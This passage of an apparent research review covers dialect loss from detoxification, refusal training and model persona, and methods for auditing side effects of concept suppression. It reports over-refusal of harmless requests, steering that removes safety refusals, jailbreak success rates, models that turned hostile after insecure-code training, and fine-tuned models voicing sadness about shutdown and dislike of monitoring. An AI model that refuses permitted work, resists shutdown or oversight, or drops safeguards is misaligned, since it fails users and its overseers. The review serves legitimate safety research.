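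The rules may also have produced unnatural AAE. In an earlier evaluation, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated text from some of the rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Awkward wording could explain some of the preference for standard English. Mire and colleagues did not train language models on the rewards, so they identified a plausible cause of dialect loss but did not measure how much loss occurs.

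### Whether the early result still holds

Recent language models still predict AAE less well than standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models, some instruction-tuned and some not. The table compares their results with those of the two early studies.

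| Study | Models | AAE perplexity relative to standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 medium before detoxification | About 3 |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4-billion-parameter model before added filters | About 2.1 |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Six instruction-trained models | 2.4 to 5.1 |
| Abdullah and Orji | Ten open models | 3.4 on average |

The studies used different texts and vocabularies, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. Still, the recent ratios are close to those of the early models before detoxification, and far below the ratio of almost 400 for GPT-2 under strong GeDi. The scarcity of AAE in the original training data could by itself explain a gap of this size, without preference training. Neither recent study compares the same models before and after preference training, and Abdullah and Orji explicitly leave that comparison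 to later work.

The range of 2.4 to 5.1 may also be too high, because a language model wrote the standard English versions of the tweets in that study, and such text may be easier for other models to predict. Abdullah and Orji avoided this problem in their main comparison by using standard English versions that people had checked. But they used a language model to write sentences in Nigerian Standard English, and these had even lower perplexity than standard American English (45.8 against 70.7).

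All six instruction-trained models gave standard English continuations lower perplexity than African American English (AAE) ones, even when the preceding text was in AAE. When asked to choose between the two after AAE text, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time. Gemma-3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% of the time in a second test with different tweets, so its preference depends heavily on the sample.

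Bias also persists in recent tests of covert stereotypes, though its size varies. Abdullah and Orji tested how models would describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate based on a sentence in each dialect. Negative adjectives were more likely after AAE, but the difference was small (0.18 standard deviations). In some scenarios, replacing the dialect with trivial information, such as a favourite colour, changed the probabilities almost as much. The bias had the same direction in nearly all ten models, which is stronger evidence than its size.

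The wording of the prompt also affects how much dialect bias a model shows. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated AAE tweets worse than equivalent standard English ones, and the difference grew when they saw both together. Naming the dialect increased it further. This is compatible with the positive overt stereotypes in GPT-3.5, because naming a dialect differs from naming a racial group. The increase came from the prompt rather than from suppression, so it is not amplification in the sense of spillover.

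The early result remains good evidence about detoxification with biased classifiers and filtered data. It is still unclear whether preference training causes a similar loss. A direct test would compare a base model with its preference-trained version on the same pairs of human-written AAE and standard texts, then count how often each model uses AAE in its replies.

### Correcting the labels

Better labels address the problem before a classifier can pass it on to a language model. Developers can tell annotators which dialect they are reading, as Sap and colleagues did, or recruit annotators who speak it. Correcting an existing dataset is cheaper than labelling a new one, and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with automatic ways to reduce bias.

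The researchers used GPT-3 to translate African American English tweets with toxic labels into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless, which they did for 954 of 8,260 tweets. One alternative was to train the classifier to rely less on dialect, and another was to train it on only the third of the data that was hardest for a model to classify. They also measured how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had reported their race.

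| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.84% | 7.24% | 12.61% |
| Less reliance on dialect | 16.07% | 7.50% | 12.55% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.71% | 6.36% | 11.67% |
| Corrected AAE labels | 12.69% | 6.93% | 10.60% |

Correcting the labels worked best, but it reduced the gap between Black and white authors only from 5.37 to 3.67 percentage points. Keeping the hardest examples reduced errors on AAE nearly as much but left the gap almost unchanged at 5.31 points, so a method can improve results on a dialect benchmark without helping the dialect's speakers much.

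Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of 50 corrected labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. A translation can remove a swear word that was harmless in context, but it can also soften a real insult, which would teach the classifier to accept toxic text. The researchers warn against using the automatic method in real applications, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. They did not use the corrected classifier to detoxify a language model, so the experiment does not show how much dialect such a model would keep.

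### Changing the language model

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned language models to give tweets in African American English and their standard English equivalents the same ratings, using the original ratings for standard English as the target. This reduced the bias for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when they rated the two versions side by side.

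*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests activation steering. The researchers subtracted the average activations for standard English from those for African American English (AAE) to find a dialect direction, then added a vector in that direction at four layers. With steering, the six models chose the AAE continuation of AAE text 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning on matching dialect raised the rate by only 6 to 12 points. Steering increased perplexity on standard English by less than 5% in five models but by 19.4% in Phi-3, so it can also have unintended effects beyond the target dialect.

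Three AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations for 200 AAE texts without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered model's continuation a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original model's a better match in 9.8%. These results concern continuations of a user's own writing, where changing the dialect replaces the user's voice. But for a chatbot's replies, Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer could therefore aim for a model that understands AAE and treats its speakers fairly, and let users choose whether it replies in the dialect.

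## Refusal training and changes in persona

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Its best-known side effect is over-refusal, in which the model also declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Refusal training might also change the model's persona, the stable character it presents through its tone, traits and self-description. A model that learns to decline one kind of request may also learn to act like the sort of character who would decline it, and so become more cautious, moralising or distant in unrelated conversations. The training would then amplify caution and suppress warmth, although it targeted neither.

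### The persona hypothesis

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bases part of its training policy on this idea. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, states that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. For example, if Claude had to recommend professional help whenever someone discussed an emotional topic, even when this did not serve the person, it might come to see itself as an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". This is one reason Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, though it keeps a few firm rules for cases where errors would be very serious. Askell and colleagues present the claim about broad effects as their current understanding and give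 no measurements to support it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose an explanation. A language model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Later training refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example then serves as evidence about what the assistant is like, because some characters would be more likely than others to give that answer. The idea resembles Bayes' rule:

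P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | request, character)

Suppose the assistant could be either considerate or self-protective, and the model initially gives the self-protective character a probability of 10%. The table shows how one refusal would change that probability.

| Request refused (invented probabilities) | Considerate character refuses | Self-protective character refuses | Probability of self-protective character afterwards |
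|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | 95% | 99% | 10.4% |
| Harmless, but mentions a drug | 5% | 60% | 57% |

Both characters refuse the dangerous request, so refusing it is almost no evidence about which character the assistant is, while refusing the harmless request is strong evidence. The hypothesis therefore predicts that training on refusals will change the persona little if a considerate person would also refuse, and more if they would not. Training does not literally carry out this calculation, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

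The wording of a refusal should matter too. If a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential, the model can deny having any or explain that it cannot share them. Marks and colleagues expect training on the false denial to make the assistant more willing to lie in general.

Marks and colleagues draw their main behavioural evidence from models trained to write insecure code when users had not asked for it. These models also expressed a wish to harm people, but the broader change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. This supports the view that models generalise from what an answer implies about the character giving it. However, the training taught harmful behaviour rather than refusal, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their account explains.

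Experiments on refusal and persona bear on three separate claims:

| Claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Refusal and persona share internal structure | Moderate: measurable but small overlap, in small models |
| Changing a model's persona changes its refusals | Strong that it can, but the direction varies |
| Refusal training changes a model's persona | Thin and mostly indirect |

### Shared structure

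A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Like the dialect direction in the previous section, it is the difference between two average activations. Researchers take one average while prompting a model to show the trait and the other while prompting it to show the opposite.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared a persona vector for compliance with a refusal direction. The cosine between the two was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Cosines with a random direction stayed below 0.05 in absolute value, so the overlap is probably real, but it is small. Removing the component along one direction would change the component along the other by only 18% of the amount removed in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

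The effect on behaviour was much larger. Steering Llama towards the compliant persona cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 2%, and Qwen's fell from 69% to 32%. Removing the persona component restored refusals to about their normal level, while removing a random component did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona influences whether a model expresses a refusal, rather than whether it works out that one is needed. Fewer refusals did not always mean harmful answers, since 56% of the steered Llama's replies were incoherent or only partly usable.

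Refusals on different subjects also share structure. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse of refusal training. They removed refusals on one subject from two models with about 7 billion parameters, then measured refusals on six other subjects. In Mistral, removing refusals about cybersecurity reduced refusals on general safety from 94% to 64% but barely affected refusals on questions involving religious bias. Removing refusals on general safety had wider effects, reducing refusals from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity and from 96.5% to 39.5% on bias, but only from 100% to 96.5% on toxicity.

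The subject whose loss of refusals spread furthest also overlapped most broadly with the others in Mistral's activations. This is weak evidence that overlap predicts the spread, because refusals were removed for only two subjects. Over-refusal also fell, from 51.5% to 10.5% in Qwen after the general safety intervention, so refusals of harmful and harmless requests seem to depend on some of the same structure. The experiment does not show that adding refusals spreads in the same way as removing them. Mushtaq and colleagues did not measure tone or character, so "emergent misalignment" in their title refers to lost refusals on other subjects.

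### How a change of persona affects refusals

The simplest way to change a model's persona is to describe a new one in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. Cao (2026) did this in *Making Your LLMs More Objective* with three models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Refusals changed for both harmful and harmless requests. Roles designed to weaken safety affected refusals, and so did ordinary roles and personality traits.

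In Llama-3.2-3B, assigning a role or trait changed whether the model refused on an average of 12.4% of harmful requests and 11.4% of harmless ones. The overall refusal rates moved by only 6.4 and 6.9 percentage points because some changes cancelled out. For example, if a model starts refusing nine requests out of 100 and stops refusing three others, twelve decisions have changed but the refusal rate has risen by only six points. A developer who compares only the overall rates would miss many of the changes.

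Fine-tuning a model's tone can also affect its refusals. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes refusal counts for four models before and after researchers trained them to sound warmer. The totals below cover tests of disinformation, medicine, trivia and truthfulness.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
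| Llama-70B | 902 | 208 |
| Llama-8B | 947 | 233 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 124 |
| Mistral-small | 177 | 559 |

Refusals fell in three models and tripled in the fourth. Training Llama-70B to sound cold left its number of refusals almost unchanged at 871, so the effect of coldness on refusals was not simply the opposite of the effect of warmth. The researchers found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", which also occur in replies that decline for reasons other than safety. Even so, the difference in direction between models makes it hard to predict how a new tone will affect refusals in an untested model.

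Training on statements about personality can have an even larger effect. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mentioned harmful requests. The model learned to disagree with statements such as "I insult people", even when the researchers disturbed its activations to make it agree. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of harmful requests fell to nearly zero, both for direct requests and for five jailbreak methods.

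The result is good evidence that training aimed at personality can change safety behaviour, but it is less clear that a change in personality was the cause. By default, every training example had the same correct answer, "I do not agree with this statement". The model may have learned to object in general, which would also lead it to decline requests. A modest increase in over-refusal fits this explanation. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the original model refused 53% and the trained model refused 66%.

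### Side effects of preventative steering

Persona vectors can also suppress a trait that a model would otherwise pick up from its training data. In preventative steering, engineers add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose a model starts with a sycophancy reading of 1, and fitting the data requires a reading of 5. Ordinary training has to raise the reading by 4. If the vector adds 3 throughout training, the change in weights only has to add 1. When the engineers remove the vector, the reading drops to 2.

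Earlier tests of the method measured its effect on general ability but not on refusals. Tang, Murillo and colleagues audited its effect on refusals in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, published in November 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts), and repeated the training at steering strengths from 0 to 3.

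The researchers measured safety with three benchmarks. HarmBench gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that succeed. StrongREJECT scores how harmful the answers are. The researchers also used the unsafe prompts from XSTest and counted how many the model answered. Lower scores are safer on all three. The table shows HarmBench results and how much of the unwanted trait remained, both without steering and at the highest steering strength. Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

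| Model | Hallucination: attack success | Hallucination: trait remaining | Sycophancy: attack success | Sycophancy: trait remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination made all three models safer on HarmBench, and StrongREJECT results followed the same trend. The steering changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. In Llama, attack success fell by 39 points while hallucination barely changed. But the smaller Qwen model still answered about 25–30% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and the larger one about 37–43%.

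Steering for sycophancy did not affect safety consistently. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose slightly, while the share of unsafe XSTest prompts it answered fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench showed no change, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61% (lower is safer), and the share of unsafe XSTest prompts answered rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that steering made the Qwen model safer, less safe or neither.

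These changes came without any apparent loss of general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the steering strengths in any series, and the models' answers remained coherent.

Tang and colleagues suggest that hallucination steering may have seemed to improve safety mostly because it counteracted damage from the hallucination data. Training on that data seems to have weakened refusals by itself, since attack success in Llama without steering was 61% afterward, compared with only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The vector could also partly represent a tendency to answer anything, because a model that invents facts answers questions when it should admit that it doesn't know. Nobody has tested this explanation. Each result comes from a single training run without a margin of error, so small changes such as Llama's increase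 of 3.7 points could be due to chance.

### What refusal training does to persona

The results so far mostly concern how persona affects refusals. To test whether refusal training changes persona, researchers would need to train one copy of a model to refuse certain requests and another on the same amount of ordinary conversation, then compare the tone and traits of the two copies in conversations unrelated to the refused requests. Little published work comes close to this. Most existing studies measure over-refusal or how models describe themselves.

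Refusal training can cause over-refusal. For comparison with their personality method, Merzouk and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to refuse explicitly harmful prompts while disturbing its activations in a similar way. This raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 53% to 99%. But the model may simply have become worse at separating harmful requests from ones that look like them. A change in persona should also affect responses to requests that don't resemble harmful ones, for example by adding warnings to a recipe or making condolences sound colder.

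The wording of the training examples also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on a refusal followed by an explanation with models trained on the explanation alone. The models trained only on explanations answered more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Replacing a stock refusal with 15 different phrasings narrowed the gap but did not close it. Because the explanations stayed the same, the refusal sentence must cause the difference. It could make the model adopt a more guarded character, or it could teach the model to associate alarming words with a stock phrase. The partial improvement from varied phrasings fits the association better, since the new phrasings were still refusals and differed mainly in style.

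### Self-description and beliefs about minds

Some developers train models to deny that they are conscious or have feelings. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, investigated whether safety training also changes what models say about other minds. They removed the refusal direction from three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and asked the models how much of a mind various things have. They also asked 500 people the same questions.

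| Average rating of mind, from 0 to 10 | People | Original model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | – | 2.17 | 4.77 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 |
| Other technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Humans | – | 7.00 | 7.57 |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for humans. Belief in the supernatural also rose, from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. Performance on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, did not change significantly. If safety training caused the low ratings in the original models, this would be a clear case of joint suppression, in which training made beliefs about animals and spirits rarer along with claims of consciousness.

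The title overstates how far the intervention restored human beliefs. It brought the rating for animals closer to the human average but moved the ratings for chatbots, other technology and natural things further away. Overall, the models' answers to 95 survey questions about religion, values and feelings became more similar to people's. For example, the original models leaned against life after death (−0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1), whereas people leaned towards it (0.61). Removing the refusal direction brought the models to −0.07.

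The bigger problem is that removing a direction only simulates a model without safety training. The direction may carry other information, and a model that can no longer refuse may also agree more readily with questionnaire statements. The rating for humans barely changed, which suggests that a general tendency to agree cannot explain everything. The size of some effects is also uncertain. An earlier paper by the same team, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), gives a regression coefficient of 2.94 for the effect on belief in God, while the later paper reports a rise of only 0.23 on a scale from 1 to 6.

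Kim and colleagues also compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turned it into a chatbot. The angle between its safety direction and its direction for attributing minds widened from 100° to 110°, making the two more opposed. The angle between the safety direction and theory of mind stayed at 86°. Instruction tuning teaches far more than refusal, so the change can't be attributed to refusal training alone. The wider angle also does not show that behaviour changed, since Ong and colleagues found that the cosine between two directions is a poor guide to what a steered model will write.

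Training a model to deny having feelings could also make it less honest. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues compare such a model to a warm, personable human who claims to have no emotions. Most people would suspect that person of hiding them. The model might similarly learn to treat the assistant as someone who hides emotions, which could make it less honest in other situations. They report no experiment that tests this prediction.

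In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured how often 115 models denied having preferences or experiences across 4,595 conversations. Each model chose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, then wrote the piece and described what its thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and experiences in 18.0%. DeTure argues that a model trained to make these denials cannot be trusted to report accurately on anything else. The study does not test this claim, because it does not compare models before and after such training or check their honesty on other subjects.

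Its results also show that a model's self-descriptions can vary widely by topic. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations but denied having experiences in 85%, so a single question about a model's inner life is a poor measure of its persona.

According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that claimed consciousness rather than denied it. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a wish for lasting memory, none of which appeared in the training text. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. Training a model to change one claim about itself can therefore also change the preferences it states, but training it to deny consciousness does not necessarily produce the opposite changes.

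Personality questionnaires may not show whether refusal training changes a model's persona. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tested models trained on replies expressing particular beliefs, using standard scales for traits such as self-esteem and loneliness. In Llama-3.1-8B, scores on the scale that matched the trained belief never changed the most. In Qwen3-8B, they did for one of three pairs of beliefs. Scoring the answers another way raised this to two of three in both models, so the result depends partly on the scoring method.

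The same experiments show why a control model matters. Training on neutral replies written as if by a person made the models less likely to advise distressed users to seek help, by 33 percentage points in Llama and 23 in Qwen. The researchers attribute the drop to learning to speak as a person, since the replies expressed no particular belief. Without a neutral control, they could have mistaken it for an effect of the beliefs. Researchers studying refusal training could make the same mistake if they compared a trained model only with the original.

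### Evidence that character training stays narrow

Anthropic's more recent experience gives some reason to doubt that small changes in training usually alter a model's whole character. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, does not reject the idea of personas. The update concerns much more capable models than the small ones in most of the experiments above.

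If training aimed directly at character often has only local effects, ordinary refusal examples may have little effect on persona. However, developers who fail to spread the traits they want may still spread others by accident, as happened when models were trained on insecure code. The persona hypothesis may reconcile these results, since it predicts that training on an answer has broad effects only when the answer is strong evidence about the character giving it.

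Researchers could test that prediction by training two copies of a model on equal numbers of refusals. One copy would refuse only clearly dangerous requests, and the other would refuse harmless requests that a considerate person would answer. If the hypothesis is right, the second copy should become colder or more guarded even in conversations with nothing to refuse, while the first should change little. If both changed equally, the cause would more likely be the style of the refusals or the fine-tuning itself.

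## How to detect spillover

After suppressing a concept, developers usually check that the target has become rare and that overall quality has held up. These checks can miss a large change in a single attribute. A fuller audit has five steps:

1. Choose the attributes to measure.
2. Give the original and suppressed models the same prompts and random seeds, and count how often each attribute appears.
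3. Subtract the unavoidable shift.
4. Apply the same method at equal strength to an unrelated concept, and subtract the change that this control edit causes.
5. Repeat the comparison at several suppression strengths.

### A worked example

Suppose an attribute appears in 40% of the original model's pictures and 52% of the suppressed model's, a rise of 12 points. To estimate the unavoidable shift, the auditor excludes the original model's pictures of the target and calculates the attribute's share of the rest. Of 1,000 pictures from the original model, 100 show the target, and 22 of those have the attribute. Of the other 900, 378 have it, which is 42%. Perfect removal would therefore have raised the share by 2 points, so the excess spillover is 10 points.

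The control edit raises the attribute from 40% to 43%. Those 3 points are probably a general effect of the method, which leaves an excess of 7 points from suppressing this particular target.

This subtraction assumes that the effects are additive and that the control concept is not correlated with the attribute. If it is correlated, the auditor must first subtract the control's own unavoidable shift. The method also fails for prompts that name the target, because almost every original picture contains it. For those prompts, the auditor has to decide what an ideal model should draw instead.

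### Choosing attributes by counting

Auditors can count which attributes accompany the target in training data or captions, as OpenAI did with "woman" and "man", or in the original model's outputs. Raw counts favour attributes that are common everywhere. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) corrects for this:

NPMI = ln[P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))] / [−ln P(a, c)]

P(a, c) is the share of examples that contain both the attribute and the target. The score is 0 if the two are independent, 1 if they occur only together and −1 if they never occur together. In the earlier dataset of a million photographs, 2% were sexual photographs with beds, compared with 0.3% expected by chance, so beds score 0.48, while snow scores −1. An audit needs to cover both the highest and lowest scores on the list, because removing the target should make attributes with negative scores more common.

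Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) automated this search in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts another network's activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can reconstruct the vector. Each number tends to respond to one recognisable concept, called a feature. The researchers ran texts through a language model, recorded which features were active and calculated NPMI for each pair of features. They kept high-scoring pairs with dissimilar descriptions, which excluded obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

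In 5,000 comments from Civil Comments, features for offensive language appeared alongside features for race, gender and religion. Xu and colleagues used labels from the same dataset to detoxify GPT-2, so a search like this could have identified mentions of minorities as an attribute to test.

### Choosing attributes by similarity

Concepts close to the target in a network's internal space are also good candidates to test for spillover. *RippleBench* (2025) measured how well Llama 3 models answered questions at different distances from the dangerous biology they had unlearned. Accuracy fell sharply near the target and, for nearly all unlearning methods, recovered as distance increased.

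Similarity is less useful for predicting the side effects of steering. Cosine similarity predicted them poorly in tests by Ong and colleagues, and the variants they tried did little better. A common safety check compares a steering vector with the refusal direction, but their similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals.

### Comparing outputs without a list

Neither method finds an attribute that is distant from the target and that the auditor did not count. Open-ended comparison, often called model diffing, instead searches for any systematic difference between two models.

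In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had both models answer the same groups of related prompts. A language model read about 20 pairs of answers from each group and proposed a difference. A second language model then used that proposal to guess which model had written each answer in a new set. The researchers kept a proposal only if it separated the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of proposals.

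The tests covered a Llama 3 model after ten factual edits and a Llama 2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Prompts | Differences proposed | Confirmed after factual edits | Confirmed after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0 |
| Openings about people and other subjects (BOLD) | 50 | 37.3 | 10 |
| Questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 15 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

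A standard yes-or-no personality test found almost no change in the edited model, but the model drifted towards the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. This looks like amplification of associated subjects, because one of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. However, the edits replaced facts instead of suppressing a concept.

The unlearned model gave vaguer answers, left blanks and assigned people the wrong roles. These differences were slight (average AUROC 0.59) and appeared almost entirely on one set of prompts, so an auditor who used only the personality statements would have missed them.

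*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a language-model method with one based on sparse autoencoders. Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had become harmful, but only the language-model method picked up that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The autoencoder method was better at finding small details, such as particular symbols.

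Researchers trained a Gemma model to assume its user was female, and both methods failed to detect this. They did detect that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but the model never expressed the assumption in its answers to the test prompts. Finding no problem in an open-ended comparison therefore doesn't rule out a hidden change.

### Comparing internal features

Methods that examine a model's internal numerical values may find changes that don't appear in its answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores two models give to possible next tokens. This comparison can reveal the effects of fine-tuning even when the models are processing text unrelated to the behaviour that the fine-tuning targeted.

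A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. Each feature has a separate vector in each model, and the relative lengths of the vectors indicate whether the models share it:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1 means the feature belongs mainly to model A, and 0.5 means both models use it equally. Ordinary training favours shared features, so in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model. They compared Qwen and Llama and found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In a separate comparison, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

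These comparisons were between unrelated models, not between a model and its suppressed copy. Reserving features also generally produced more false positives in synthetic data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that features that appear exclusive to one model can arise partly from how the crosscoder is trained. Steering with a feature and checking the model's behaviour helps separate real differences from these artefacts.

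For image generators, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DriftScope*, gave original and edited models 10,000 identical prompts with identical seeds. They used a sparse autoencoder to measure how strongly each concept appeared in the pictures, then calculated:

drift = σ(average activation after editing − average activation before)

A score of 0.5 means the concept did not change, a higher score means it became stronger, and a lower score means it became weaker. When the researchers changed only the seeds, scores stayed close to 0.5. Most edited models, including models that had unlearned nudity, had many scores near 0 and 1. The test can therefore detect both amplification and joint suppression.

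The DriftScope tool searches for words whose cross-attention maps differ most between two models. After SPM removed nudity, the most affected words included "body", "goddess" and "woman". After ESD removed it, they included "seal", "cross" and "boyfriend", which few auditors would have thought to test. The tool measures only the size of a difference, so an auditor still has to generate pictures to find out what changed.

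### How many outputs to compare

Two samples from the same model never match exactly. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends measuring this noise with a null test, which compares two independent samples from one unchanged model. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the model's varying answers rather than from the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than improving the judge would have.

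The number of independent outputs needed from each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of outputs with an attribute after suppression takes roughly 1,600 outputs per model. This assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. Detecting a one-point change takes about 39,000 outputs per model.

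The 7-point excess in the worked example equals 52 − 43 − 2, so its uncertainty comes mostly from the suppressed and control models. With 1,600 independent pictures from each model, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points. With 200 pictures from each, it is about 10 points, so the auditor could not distinguish the excess from zero.

Using the same prompts and seeds for both models can reduce the number of samples required. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, about 780 pairs are enough to detect the five-point change. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake, which is to apply this reduction to the variance of one model instead of both. That would give only 390 pairs. Sharing seeds helps less with language models, because two texts quickly diverge once they differ by a token.

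Repeated outputs from one prompt provide less information than the same number of outputs from different prompts. Suppose an auditor generates ten pictures for each of 160 prompts, and pictures from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. These 1,600 pictures estimate one model's share only as precisely as 1,600 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 570, independent pictures would. *evalci* (2026), a statistical software library, accounts for this correlation by resampling whole groups of related outputs when it calculates the margin of error.

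### Control edits

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) used an early form of control edit. It removed a linguistic property from a language model's activations, then compared the damage with the damage from removing random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Before any edit, BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy.

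| Property removed | Accuracy after INLP | Random control for INLP | Accuracy after LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In the control, removing the same number of random directions did even more damage than INLP, so the INLP result in the first row is no evidence that BERT depends heavily on grammatical relations. LEACE removes far fewer directions, and its effect clearly exceeded the control's in all three cases.

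A single control edit can mislead, because some random directions affect the model much more than others. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found enough variation that a researcher could conclude by chance that an important feature was irrelevant. Several controls give a range to compare the tested edit with.

For steering, an unrelated concept is a better control than a random direction. Random directions barely changed the behaviour of the models that Ong and colleagues tested, but steering towards real behaviours had a strong common effect. A single pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in their results. Steering an unrelated behaviour as a control could reveal this pattern, which a random direction would miss.

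The two edits also need to be equally strong. The same setting may remove 99% of one concept and 60% of another, so auditors should adjust the settings until each edit removes the same share of its target concept.

### Several strengths

Repeating the audit at different suppression strengths helps separate a real effect from chance. It can also reveal spillover that keeps growing after the target concept is gone. The table extends the worked example.

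| Strength (invented data) | Target | Attribute after suppression | Attribute after control edit | Unavoidable shift | Remaining excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4% | 45% | 41% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
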